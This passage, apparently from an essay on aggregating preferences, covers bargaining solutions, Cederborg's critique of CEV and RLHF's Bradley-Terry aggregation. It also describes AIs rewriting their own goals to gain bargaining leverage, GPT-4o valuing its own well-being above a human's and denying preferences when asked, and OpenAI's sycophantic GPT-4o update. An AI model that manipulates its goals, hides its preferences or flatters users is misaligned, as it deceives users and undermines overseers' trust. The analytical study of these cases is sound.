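where d is the number of deaths and c is her comfort, from 0 to 1. This function has both a ceiling and a floor. The first death lowers her utility by about 0.01, ten times as much as losing all her comfort, so she would give up every comfort to prevent it. But after 700 deaths, all possible further deaths together could lower it by only about 0.0009. She would then choose complete comfort over preventing any number of further deaths. The bound has turned someone who regards life as almost sacred into someone who stops caring once enough people have died.

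A bound does less harm when the value concerns something that can happen only once. Suppose a father's utility is 0.999 if his only child lives and 0 if not, plus 0.001 times his comfort. No amount of comfort could persuade him to accept the child's death, or even a risk of it much above 0.1%. He would accept a much smaller risk to drive to the beach, as most loving parents do. But when a planner adds his function to other people's, his hunger counts for almost nothing, as it did for the woman who cared about the number of stars, because everything he wants apart from his child's life takes up a thousandth of his scale.

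Lexical priority represents an absolute value more literally. It works like dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. We compare two options by the number of deaths first, and by comfort only if those numbers are equal. The seven-hundredth death then matters as much as the first, and no amount of comfort outweighs either.

But when outcomes are uncertain, we have to compare expected deaths, which are almost never exactly equal. Going out for coffee slightly changes the chance of a fatal accident, so whether to go depends entirely on that change, even if it is one in 10³⁰. In practice the woman's comfort would never matter. This violates an axiom of expected utility theory, that a small enough probability can offset how good or bad any outcome is, so no single number for each outcome can represent her preferences. Beckstead and Thomas describe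 the same pattern in agents obsessed with infinite value, who always choose the higher chance of an infinite payoff whatever else they lose.

She could treat risks as equal when they differ by less than one in a million. But then she would accept an extra risk of one in two million for a coffee, and the same again for each one after that. After two million steps, she would have exchanged perfect safety for certain death, a trade she would never make directly. Her preferences would be intransitive, which is the remaining option in Beckstead and Thomas's result.

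Lexical priority causes even more trouble in a group. If a planner puts absolute values first, one person with such a value outweighs any number of people without one, whose food and health would only break ties. Everyone therefore has a reason to claim an absolute value. And if two people hold opposed absolute values, such as never killing an animal and performing an animal sacrifice that their religion requires, the planner still has to decide how much each value counts.

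## Bargaining with someone who wants others harmed

A planner who can't decide how much each person should count could instead look for the outcome that everyone would agree to. Bargaining theory does this by comparing each outcome with the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. The best-known method, which John Nash proposed in 1950, selects the outcome with the largest product of everyone's gains over that point.

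### Why the product ignores scale

Suppose two people are dividing one unit of food, and neither gets any if they can't agree. The first person gets x units and a utility of kx, and the second gets the rest and a utility of 1 − x. The product of their gains is kx(1 − x). Changing k scales this product equally for every split, so it is largest at x = 1/2 whether k is 1 or a million. The sum of their gains is 1 + (k − 1)x, so maximising it gives all the food to the first person whenever k exceeds 1.

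Nash's solution is still consistent with Harsanyi's theorem, because it also maximises a weighted sum, with each person's weight equal to one divided by their gain under that solution. In the food example the weights are 2/k and 2, so the weighted sum is 2 for every possible split, and maximising the product of the gains selects the equal split from among them.

In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a paper about agents who cooperate without being able to communicate, Treutlein (2023) reviews the axioms behind Nash's bargaining solution. No one should end up below the disagreement point, and it should be impossible to make one party better off without making another worse off. The result should not depend on the parties' names or the units used to measure their utility. It also should not change if an option the parties would not have chosen is removed. With this last axiom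 added, Nash's solution is the only one that satisfies them all.

That axiom solves the problem of the woman who lost food under range normalisation because she wished for an elephant. If the four people bargain and would get nothing without an agreement, they don't buy the elephant and each gets 25 units. The wish about the number of stars also has no effect on the bargain, because the number is the same whether or not the parties agree.

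Nash's method also limits the utility monster's share. If the monster and the thousand ordinary people would all get nothing without an agreement, the monster takes about 2 of the 1,000 units and each person gets almost 1. The monster gets twice as much as each person because every extra unit benefits it as much as the last. Its share is the same whether it gains 100 or a million per unit.

But the method also gives no extra weight to how much the dying kindergarten child has at stake. Suppose that without an agreement the four healthy children keep their 1,000 toys each and the fifth child dies. The extra toys then gain her nothing and the cure gains the others nothing, so the product of the gains is zero for both options. The children can do better by agreeing on a lottery. If the cure has probability p, the product is proportional to p(1 − p)⁴, which is largest when p is 1/5. The child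 gets a one in five chance of living, and her chance would be the same if the others stood to gain stickers instead of toys.

She does much better if she can trade, because in a bargain an intense need helps a person only if they have something to give up. Suppose she also has 1,000 toys, and her life is worth a million toys to her. She can offer 250 toys to each of the other children in return for the cure. Nash's solution is this deal, which saves her life and takes every toy she has.

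Treutlein prefers bargaining to adding up normalised utilities because maximising the sum can leave someone worse off than they would have been without an agreement. In one example, the first party can give the second 3 units of utility by giving up 1, and the second has nothing worthwhile to offer in return. Under variance normalisation, the first party should help. Treutlein objects that a rational agent would refuse to take part. The objection is strong when the parties are free to refuse, but in the kindergarten the healthy children ought to give up a toy even if they get nothing for it.

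The main alternative to Nash's solution, by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, scales each person's utility so that the disagreement point is 0 and the best they could get is 1. It then picks the outcome that gives everyone the highest equal score. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing 100 kilograms of rice, and Bob has no use for more than 50. Nash's solution gives them 50 each. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives Ann about 67 and Bob about 33, so that each gets two thirds of the most they could use. As with Nash's solution, the units used to measure each person's utility don't affect the result, but Bob's share now depends on how much rice Ann could use.

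The two methods also treat allies differently. Treutlein imagines three people dividing a surplus, two of whom have the same goal. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives that goal half of the surplus, as if the two were one person, while Nash's gives it two thirds. Treutlein thinks Nash's division is fairer, but it is riskier with digital minds, because a mind that made 998 copies of itself would get 99.9% of a surplus it shared with one human.

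### Making disagreement worse

Nash's solution depends on how bad the disagreement point is, though not on the units of anyone's utility. Suppose two people are dividing £100, and the first can burn £60 of the second's savings if they don't agree. If the first person gets £x, the second gains £(160 − x) compared with disagreement. Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains, x(160 − x), so the first person gets £80. If the first person could burn £100 of the second's savings, the first person would get all of the £100 being divided.

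We could exclude such threats by setting the disagreement point at what each party would do if there were no bargaining. Armstrong (2013), in *Gains from trade*, thinks the status quo best separates threats, which make it worse, from offers, which improve it. But this doesn't help with someone who would burn the money for pleasure. That person would burn it anyway, so the burning stays in the disagreement point.

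### A parliament for humanity

Cederborg found this problem in Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), a plan for an AI meant to serve everyone. Yudkowsky proposed it for an extremely advanced AI whose designers can reliably give it a very complicated goal. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would do what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could, and understood themselves perfectly. It would act only where most people's wishes agreed after this reflection. It might stop something from killing everyone, for example, but leave people to choose their own pizza toppings.

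CEV isn't supposed to be a simple majority vote. Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that an animal-rights activist should not have to seize control of the AI to protect animals. Few people would strongly want to hurt animals once a superintelligence could meet their other needs, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. As a possible mechanism, he points to Bostrom's idea of a parliament, in which delegates use their limited influence on the decisions that matter most to them. Bostrom proposed it for choosing between moral theories, but in the version for CEV each delegate represents a person.

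The delegates must negotiate as if a randomly drawn vote will decide the outcome, although the proposal with the most votes actually wins. Suppose 600 of 1,000 delegates want to turn a field into a football pitch and 400 want a garden. Each plan is worth 1 to its supporters and 0 to everyone else, and dividing the field is worth 0.7 to everyone. In an ordinary vote, the pitch would win. When the delegates assume a random draw, football supporters expect a value of 0.6 and garden supporters expect 0.4. Both groups prefer the 0.7 they would get from dividing the field, so all 1,000 delegates vote for that.

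### Bill's vote

The same rule gives enormous power to someone like Cederborg's Bill, who wants everyone else to suffer. Suppose Bill is one of 1,000 voters, and the AI could inflict a million units of harm on each of the other 999. Their delegates must act as if Bill's vote has a one in a thousand chance of deciding the outcome, so each of the 999 faces an expected loss of 1,000 units. Each delegate will therefore accept up to 1,000 units of certain harm to its own voter to persuade Bill's delegate to vote for something else.

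The size of the concession depends on how Bill feels about smaller harms. If his satisfaction is proportional to the harm, he won't settle for less than 1,000 units each, because that is what he expects from the draw. If his satisfaction rises with the square root of the harm, he would be as happy with 1 unit each for certain as with the draw, and maximizing Nash's product gives a deal of just under 2 units each. In both cases, doubling the harm the AI could inflict doubles the concession.

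The others' delegates accept real harm to avoid a lottery, but no vote will ever be drawn. If they had refused, the 999 votes for a good future would have beaten Bill's single vote, and the others would have been safe.

A larger electorate makes each vote less likely to be drawn, but an AI that can think of worse things to do can offset this. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) describes a few fanatics among billions of people who sincerely believe that heretics deserve the worst possible punishment. Their delegates in the parliament agree to a lesser one, in which the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, all of whom the heretic cares about as much as possible, and tortures them for 10¹⁵ subjective years. The heretics' delegates vote for this as long as the AI could think of something far worse. Compared with that worse outcome, the difference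 between the lesser punishment and a good future is so small that the parliament treats the heretics as almost indifferent between them.

A reviewer of Cederborg's post pointed out that the problem doesn't need such huge numbers. It could arise among five people deciding about cake and spanking if one of them is a sadist.

Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a 2023 note on Arbital. In his example, 1% of people would like to create a hell for everyone but themselves, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For everyone else, a random draw has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would be slightly better off with nothing, so the 1% can demand the entire future in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky calls this more than enough reason not to start negotiations from a random draw. He adds that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself,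 isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

### Allowing only improvements for everyone

One possible remedy is to allow only proposals that make nobody worse off. If we measure "worse off" from the random draw, this rule would still allow the deal with Bill, because everyone prefers that deal to a one in a thousand chance of the worst harm.

We could measure from the world as it is before the AI acts. This would be a major improvement, because the AI couldn't torture anyone to please Bill. But it also couldn't cure anyone's illness, because Bill would be disappointed. A single person whose preferences are the exact opposite of someone else's would block every change that affects the two of them. Less extreme disagreements would also cause trouble in a population of billions. If one person thinks it wrong for an AI to revive extinct animals and another thinks it wrong not to, neither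 choice is sure to satisfy the rule.

Someone with milder spite might accept compensation. Suppose Bill also gains 1 unit of utility from each unit of money and loses 0.001 for every unit of utility that another person gains. An improvement worth 10 to each of the 999 others lowers his utility by about 10, so a payment of 10 units of money would win his consent. The payment is small for a group of 1,000, but it rewards Bill for his spite and encourages other people to claim the same feelings.

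The others could refuse to include Bill, since they would gain nothing by admitting someone who opposes whatever they want. People ordinarily do the same with a business partner who wants them bankrupt. But an AI that is supposed to serve everyone would need a rule about whom to exclude, and a majority could use such a rule against unpopular minorities as well as against Bill.

### Dropping the random draw

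Without the imaginary draw, Bill's delegate has one vote out of 1,000 and nothing to bargain with. Cederborg objects that this would be a fundamentally different kind of AI, in which any united majority, however narrow, could do anything to everyone else. If 501 of the 1,000 voters were fanatics, they could impose the worst punishment without negotiating. The gardeners would lose their half of the field, and the animal-rights activist would have no more influence than anybody else.

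Giving each person an equal share of the resources, instead of an equal chance of deciding, protects people only if nobody may use their share to hurt others. Otherwise, in Yudkowsky's example, the 1% could spend their 1% of the resources on creating hell. If both heaven and hell grow in proportion to the resources spent on them, everyone else's expected utility is again −0.01.

Cederborg suggests a similar restriction, but on the preferences that the AI considers. The AI would ignore any preference about a person unless it counts as concern for that person's well-being or that person approves of taking it into account. The fanatics' wish to punish the heretics would then have no effect on the AI, so the heretics' delegates would have no reason to make concessions.

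This protection addresses what Cederborg sees as the source of the problem, which is that billions of other people decide which preferences the AI adopts about Steve. He thinks any AI that does what a group wants has this fault, whether the group bargains or votes. He considers some protection of this kind necessary but not sufficient.

It is hard to decide which preferences are about Steve. Someone might want suffering to exist without caring who suffers, and the AI could satisfy that wish by creating new minds to torture. This would be terrible for Steve if he cared about those minds, but the wish doesn't refer to him. The rule would also disregard a woman's wish to see the man who attacked her go to prison, except as a way of keeping people safe, because the man would not approve. Many people would accept this in order to exclude the fanatics' wishes, but others think punishment is part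 of justice.

### A slug and a galaxy

Bill gains influence from how much he could hurt other people, but a party can also gain influence from how little the others could do for it. In *Gains from trade*, Armstrong imagines a bargain between a republic that controls a galaxy and a slug that may own one leaf. If we scaled both utility functions from 0 to 1 and added them, a sizeable fraction of the galaxy's production would go to the slug. Armstrong objects that the republic, which represents the merged preferences of countless individuals, would never agree to this.

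His alternative gives each party a utility of 0 at the default point, where they don't trade, and 1 if it could control all of the other's decisions. The agreement then maximises the sum. Suppose the republic has a million units of resources, the slug has one, and both value each unit equally. The republic would gain 1 unit by controlling the slug, so its weight is 1. The slug would gain a million units by controlling the republic, so its weight is one in a million. The sum is therefore highest when the republic gets everything, including the leaf.

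Armstrong considers it an advantage that the method reflects power. But Wei Dai pointed out in the comments that a tiny difference in power can decide the whole bargain. Suppose Alice has 1.01 units, Carol has 1, and both value every unit equally. Alice would gain 1 unit by controlling Carol, and Carol would gain 1.01 by controlling Alice. Alice's weight is therefore about 1% larger, and she gets all 2.01 units. Nash's solution would leave both with what they have, because neither can gain without the other losing.

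Another commenter noticed that Alice could now lose by accepting a gift. If she accepts 0.1 units on the condition that Carol gets 0.12, Carol will have 1.12 units to Alice's 1.11 and will take everything.

The method can also favour whoever gains least from having more. In Dai's other example, Alice and Bob have one unit each. Alice values every unit equally, but Bob values units beyond his first only a ninth as much, and gains nothing beyond 1.9 units. Since controlling Alice would raise his utility by only 0.1, the method multiplies his utility by ten. His second unit then counts for slightly more than Alice's first, so he ends up with 1.9 units and Alice with 0.1.

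Armstrong replied that agents who don't know whom they will meet should accept the risk of losing, because on average they will gain more from deals that favour them than they lose from deals that don't. Dai answered with an example in which Alice is equally likely to meet someone slightly richer, and lose everything, or someone with almost nothing, and gain very little. Armstrong agreed that in that case Alice should prefer another method, and said his argument assumed complete ignorance about the other party. Few agents are that ignorant; the republic, for example, knows that it is richer than a slug.

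Treutlein rejects the method because it doesn't guarantee that everyone gains. Armstrong had said one could restrict it to deals that make nobody worse off. This would protect Alice and the slug, but it would give up the higher average that he thought made the method attractive.

### Changing what one wants

A commenter on *Gains from trade* warned that if everyone had to bargain this way, people could gain by changing their own utility functions. Bob got 1.9 units because he had so little use for more, so Alice would benefit from wanting less herself. Changing what one wants is hard for people but might be easy for an AI that can edit its own code.

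An AI would normally have a reason to keep its goals. If it wants paperclips and considers wanting thumbtacks instead, it will judge the change by how many paperclips would result, and there would probably be fewer. The exception is when other agents can see at least part of its utility function and will treat it differently if it changes.

Suppose two AIs are dividing $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. The first modifies itself to find any share below $80 unbearable and proves this by showing its code. The second is better off accepting $20 than getting nothing, so the first gets $30 more than it would from an equal split. Nash's solution also gives the first AI $80 if it hates smaller shares enough. Ignoring the units of utility doesn't prevent this, because the AI, like the stamp collector, now has different preferences. If both AIs make the same change, no split is acceptable to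 both, and neither gets anything.

An AI could also protect itself from blackmail by making itself hate giving in, since a blackmailer who knew this would have nothing to gain. If it wants paperclips and expects enemies to try to hurt it, it could even modify itself to detest green paperclips. The enemies would then make green paperclips out of spite, which would satisfy the AI's original desire for paperclips.

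These changes are useful only when other agents are strong enough to matter, so an AI much more powerful than everyone else has little reason to make them. They are also risky. An AI that wants paperclips might come to care equally about thumbtacks to win an ally's trust. It could then judge a second change by its new goals and agree to destroy all paperclips in return for enough thumbtacks. To prevent this, it would have to build into the first change a refusal to accept anything worse by its original standard.

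In the parliament for CEV, a delegate would gain the most by becoming like Bill. A superintelligence could easily expose a delegate who only pretended to want others harmed, but one who had truly acquired the wish would pass any test of sincerity. The superintelligence could try to disregard preferences that people adopted to bargain better, and ask what they would have wanted otherwise. This might be possible for a recent change in an AI's code. It is much harder for humans, since evolution may have given us anger and a desire for revenge partly because they made our ancestors dangerous to cheat.

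## Learning one reward from many people's comparisons

Scaling and bargaining both start from existing utility functions, but companies that train language models have none for their users. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they instead show people, called raters, two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use many of these choices to give every possible answer a single score, called a reward, and then train the model to produce answers with higher rewards. Because raters never report a number, they can't claim that an answer matters a million times as much to them as to anyone else, even when it does.

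### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score s(A) and answer B has score s(B), the probability that a rater chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. Conversely, if a share p of raters choose A, its lead is ln(p/(1 − p)). Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predicted choices, but multiplying the scores does, so their scale isn't arbitrary, unlike that of a utility function.

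Developers train a neural network, the reward model, to assign scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has compared. When developers train the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, they also limit how far it can move from its original behaviour. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

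The formula treats all the raters as one person whose choices vary at random. If one person chooses A 90% of the time, the preference for A is probably clear but not overwhelming. In a crowd, the same 90% may mean that nine people in ten always choose A and the tenth always chooses B.

### What 90% leaves out

Suppose 90% of raters prefer A by 1 unit of utility and 10% prefer B by 1,000 units, all on a common scale. B is then better on average by 100 − 0.9 = 99.1 units. If the 10% preferred B by only 1 unit, A would be better by 0.8. If raters always choose the answer they prefer, they choose A 90% of the time in both cases, so the reward learned by a Bradley-Terry model is higher for A by ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 in both.

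An answer's lead therefore depends on how many raters agree, regardless of how much they care. If 99% of raters prefer one spelling of a word, that spelling leads by 4.6, while an answer that would prevent a serious injury leads by 0.4 if 60% prefer it. The language model's reward then rises about eleven times as much for choosing the preferred spelling as for giving the answer that would prevent the injury.

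*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Their choices train the chatbot to mention the grant less often. The answers become slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the grant to afford college.

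### A voting rule nobody chose

With more than two answers, a minority can sometimes win, but not because its preference is intense. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry scores rank the answers by Borda count if raters make enough comparisons and compare every pair equally often. In Borda voting, an option gets a point each time a voter ranks it above another option. For comparisons, an answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer.

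Suppose 90% of raters rank A first, B second and nine poor answers below them. The other 10% rank B first, the nine poor answers next and A last. A beats every other answer 90% of the time. B beats A 10% of the time and the nine poor answers every time, so its average win rate is 91%. B gets the highest score, although 90% of raters prefer A.

The intense minority in the earlier example needed a result like this. But B would still win if the minority liked A almost as much as B, and A would win if the developers included seven poor answers instead of nine. Sen's doubt about rules that count the options ranked between two others applies here too.

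An answer's Borda count is also the share of answers that a rater likes less than that one, averaged over all raters. Every rater's contribution therefore lies between 0 and 1, as under range normalisation, but it depends only on the order of the answers, so advice that saves one rater's life can't contribute more than another rater's favourite joke. This hurts the students who need the grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues don't consider it purely a fault. They warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

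The scores rank answers by average utility if raters' opinions vary in the same way about every answer. They can get the ranking wrong when opinions are far more divided about some answers than others, as with the Pell Grant. A better way of fitting the scores wouldn't always help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when raters always choose the answer they prefer, even unlimited comparisons can't always show which answer has the higher average utility.

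Comparisons can still show where raters disagree, so they propose giving each answer a range of possible scores. They tested this on a mix of comparisons about helpfulness and comparisons about harmlessness, without labelling which were which. On prompts designed to make a chatbot misbehave, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. When they judged each answer by the bottom of its range, this fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Using the bottom of the range gives more weight to objections, but it gives a grave objection no more weight than a mild one that raters make just as often.

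A company that pools people's comparisons has adopted a voting rule, even if unintentionally. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that choosing such a rule is a moral decision. Learning from people's preferences may therefore only move the moral question into the choice of rule, where it is harder to notice.

### How far average utility can fall

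Real raters hesitate, and their hesitation contains some information about intensity. Someone who barely prefers A will often choose B, while someone whose life depends on B will almost never choose A. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, represent this by giving each rater a separate Bradley-Terry model. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a rater chooses A over B with probability

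1 / (1 + exp(β × (u(B) − u(A))))

where β measures how reliably raters choose the answer they prefer.

Let β be 5, and suppose that 90% of raters get 0.02 from A and nothing from B, while 10% get 1 from B and nothing from A. The majority chooses A only 52.5% of the time, and the minority chooses B 99.3% of the time. Because the minority's preference is so much stronger, raters overall choose B 53% of the time, and B is also better on average.

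But if the majority gets 0.05 from A instead, raters choose A 50.7% of the time, even though B is worth 0.1 on average and A only 0.045. The minority's preference is twenty times as strong as the majority's, but it shifts each person's choices only about eight times as far from an even split. Nobody can choose an answer more than 100% of the time, so beyond some point a stronger preference hardly changes how often a person chooses it.

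Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by what they call distortion, which is the best possible average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, in the worst case. Choosing A in the last example gives a ratio of 0.1/0.045, or about 2.2. They prove that if each rater compares only one pair, and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

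This is about 2.5 when β is 5 and about 10 when β is 20.

The proof uses a population in which 10% of raters get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from the rest, while the other 90% get 0 from the special answer and 0.044 from each of the others. With β at 5, the raters split evenly on every pair of answers, so their choices don't reveal which answer is special. Yet the special answer is worth 0.1 on average, and each of the others only about 0.04.

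Standard RLHF can do worse than this minimum. When β is large, its distortion is at least about β, even with no limit on how far the language model can move from its original behaviour. With such a limit, its distortion can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum in both cases. It looks for a mixture of answers that raters would prefer to any other permitted mixture at least half the time.

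The exponential loss arises because RLHF can give a tiny minority far too much weight. Suppose β is 10, and 4,999 of 5,000 raters get a utility of 1 from answer C, 0.1 from A and 0 from B. The remaining rater gets 1 from B and 0 from the others. C beats both A and B almost every time, but B wins about 2.5 of every 10,000 comparisons with C, while A wins only about 2.2. If raters hardly ever compare A with B, these rare wins give B a higher score than A.

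Now suppose the original language model almost never gives answer C, and the limit on training keeps C rare. RLHF then trains the model to give B, which is worth 0.0002 on average, instead of A, which is worth 0.1. One rater in 5,000 has determined this result, even though nobody reported a large number.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that a chatbot can give different users different answers. Their method serves different mixtures of answers to different, possibly overlapping groups of users, and guarantees each group the same bound on distortion that Nash learning guarantees only for the whole population. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

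This would help low-income students if the chatbot knew who they were, because it could tell them about the Pell Grant without bothering anyone else. It can't help when everyone has to live with the same decision, as in the kindergarten. Brodkey and colleagues also note that as β grows, comparisons stop revealing intensity. Comparisons from raters who never hesitate show what people prefer, but not how much.

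### Exaggerating without large numbers

Raters may also lie. In the example with nine poor answers, A's supporters could claim to prefer all nine to B. B's average would then fall from 91% to 10%, and A would win. Score voters have a similar reason to push their scores to 0 or 1.

Exaggeration becomes more powerful when developers try to measure intensity. One way to measure it is to collect many comparisons from each rater, fit a separate reward function to each person's choices and average the results. Suppose a rater mildly prefers A to B and would honestly choose A 60% of the time, which makes A's fitted reward 0.4 higher than B's. By choosing A 99% of the time instead, the rater raises the difference to 4.6 and outweighs eleven honest people who prefer B just as mildly.

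Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, under one existing method that maximises average reward, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, the rater disagrees strongly with everyone else and gains influence by overstating a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

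A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a theorem about voting to prove that such a method must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two outcomes. With k raters, a strategyproof method may achieve only 1/k of the best average utility.

They therefore settle for an approximately strategyproof method. It estimates how much weight each rater puts on each of several features, then uses the median weight for each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty. Nobody gains much by lying if the language model can adjust every feature independently and the comparisons cover enough cases. Under their assumptions, the result also approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

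Exaggeration has little effect on a median because making the highest or lowest value more extreme doesn't change the middle one. For the same reason, a median doesn't reflect a real emergency that only one person reports. If four kindergarten children put a weight of 1 on the toys and the fifth puts a weight of minus a million on them, the median is still 1. Other researchers have proposed paying raters in ways that reward honesty, which could preserve more information about intensity, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

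### Preferences that are almost certain

Large leads in score can also appear when raters are honest and nearly unanimous. Raising the share who choose A from 50% to 52% adds 0.08 to A's lead, but raising it from 98.01% to 99.99% adds 5.3. If every rater chooses A, no finite lead fits the data best. Developers can keep the lead finite by penalizing large scores, but the size of the lead then depends partly on the penalty they choose.

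Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show how this affects comparisons that no rater has made. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of choosing A over C are the odds of choosing A over B multiplied by the odds of choosing B over C. Suppose raters choose A over B 99% of the time and B over C 2% of the time. These odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 49, so the odds of choosing A over C are about 2 to 1.

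Now suppose a developer trains two reward models on these data, and small accidents of training make them differ slightly about A and B.

| | A over B | B over C | Implied A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' choices | 99% | 2% | 66.9% |
| First reward model | 99.99% | 2% | 99.5% |
| Second reward model | 98.01% | 2% | 50.1% |

Both models match the raters' choices to within one percentage point, but one predicts that raters would almost certainly choose A over C, while the other gives roughly even odds. More data would distinguish the models only slowly. If 98.01% of all raters would choose A over B, there would still be a 13% chance that 100 raters all chose A.

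Xu and Kankanhalli looked for the same effect in a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They wrote artificial data about dogs, cats and birds in which, for example, 99% of the comparisons favoured dogs over cats. They varied the share that favoured cats over birds and included no comparisons of dogs with birds. After training the model with DPO, they asked it 200 times whether it preferred dogs or birds. Small changes in the data sometimes moved its answers from almost always birds to almost always dogs. Some of the jumps happened where the formula didn't predict them, so the experiment supports the general warning better than the exact formula. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that the mismatch may reflect the model's existing biases or difficulties in training.

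In slides about the work, Xu and Kankanhalli report that such strong preferences are not uncommon in reward models tested on a public dataset of comparisons. They think accepting the instability may suit a model that only has to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow area, while weakening the strong preferences may suit a general-purpose model. But some preferences are nearly unanimous for a good reason, such as the preference for an answer that doesn't help a poisoner, and weakening all strong preferences would weaken these along with any that training produced by accident. Asking raters to rank three or more answers at once also reduces the instability, though such data are more expensive to collect.

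### Exchange rates in a model's own choices

Researchers can also ask a language model to make the comparisons and infer a utility function from its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this with 23 models in *Utility Engineering* (NeurIPS 2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a coffee mug or receiving $5,000, and asked each model which of two it preferred, with only "A" or "B" allowed as a reply. They asked about each selected pair 20 times, ten in each order, so that a habit of replying "A" would cancel out.

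They then gave each outcome x a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), and adjusted these to fit the choices:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92% of the choices that the researchers had held back for testing, compared with about 50% for random replies.

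To find exchange rates, they asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when someone asks about them directly.

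These ratios are very sensitive to a, which measures how much the model's choices respond to the number of lives. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference in b. A rate of ten to one takes a difference of 1.15 when a is 0.5, but only 0.23 when a is 0.1. A slight lean towards one country can therefore look like an enormous difference in value if the model's choices depend little on the number of lives. On the same two curves, an eleventh life adds the same utility for both countries, which doesn't fit the idea that one country's people are worth a tenth as much as the other's.

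The result is still troubling, because a model that valued all lives equally would choose ten over one regardless of country, and according to the fitted curves GPT-4o is indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues also repeated their measurements with different languages, wording and option labels to check that the utilities didn't depend on one way of asking.

The researchers acknowledge that their questions don't specify what else is true of the world. If a model's answers assume that cancer has already been cured, news of a cure might get a low utility, so utilities from different models aren't perfectly comparable. The utilities also don't fully predict what a model does. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models' answers matched the option with the highest fitted utility a little more than 60% of the time.

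As a possible remedy, they retrained a small Llama model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly simulated with language models. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73% to 91%. But the training target for each comparison was the share of simulated citizens who preferred each outcome. If one citizen in ten had far more at stake than the others, the model would still learn only that nine in ten preferred the other outcome.

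## Several rewards added together in one training run

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several rewards at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes this reward and several other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

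Each change had looked beneficial separately, and the combined model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. OpenAI also tried it with a few users, who seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to expose the problem, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same feedback it had just added to the reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test before release tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released it.

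The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or personality, even when it can't measure them exactly. OpenAI had said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The detailed account doesn't give the weight of each reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the new one.

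### Why the reward with the widest spread wins

Even equal weights can give one reward nearly all the influence. Suppose a model writes many answers to a question, and two independent rewards score them with standard deviations of 1 and 50. The variances of independent rewards add up, so the total has a standard deviation of √(1² + 50²), or about 50.01. Each reward's correlation with the total is its standard deviation divided by 50.01, which is 0.02 for the first and 0.9998 for the second. Training the model to increase the total therefore barely increases the first reward.

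Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, give the general formula for the correlation between one reward and the total:

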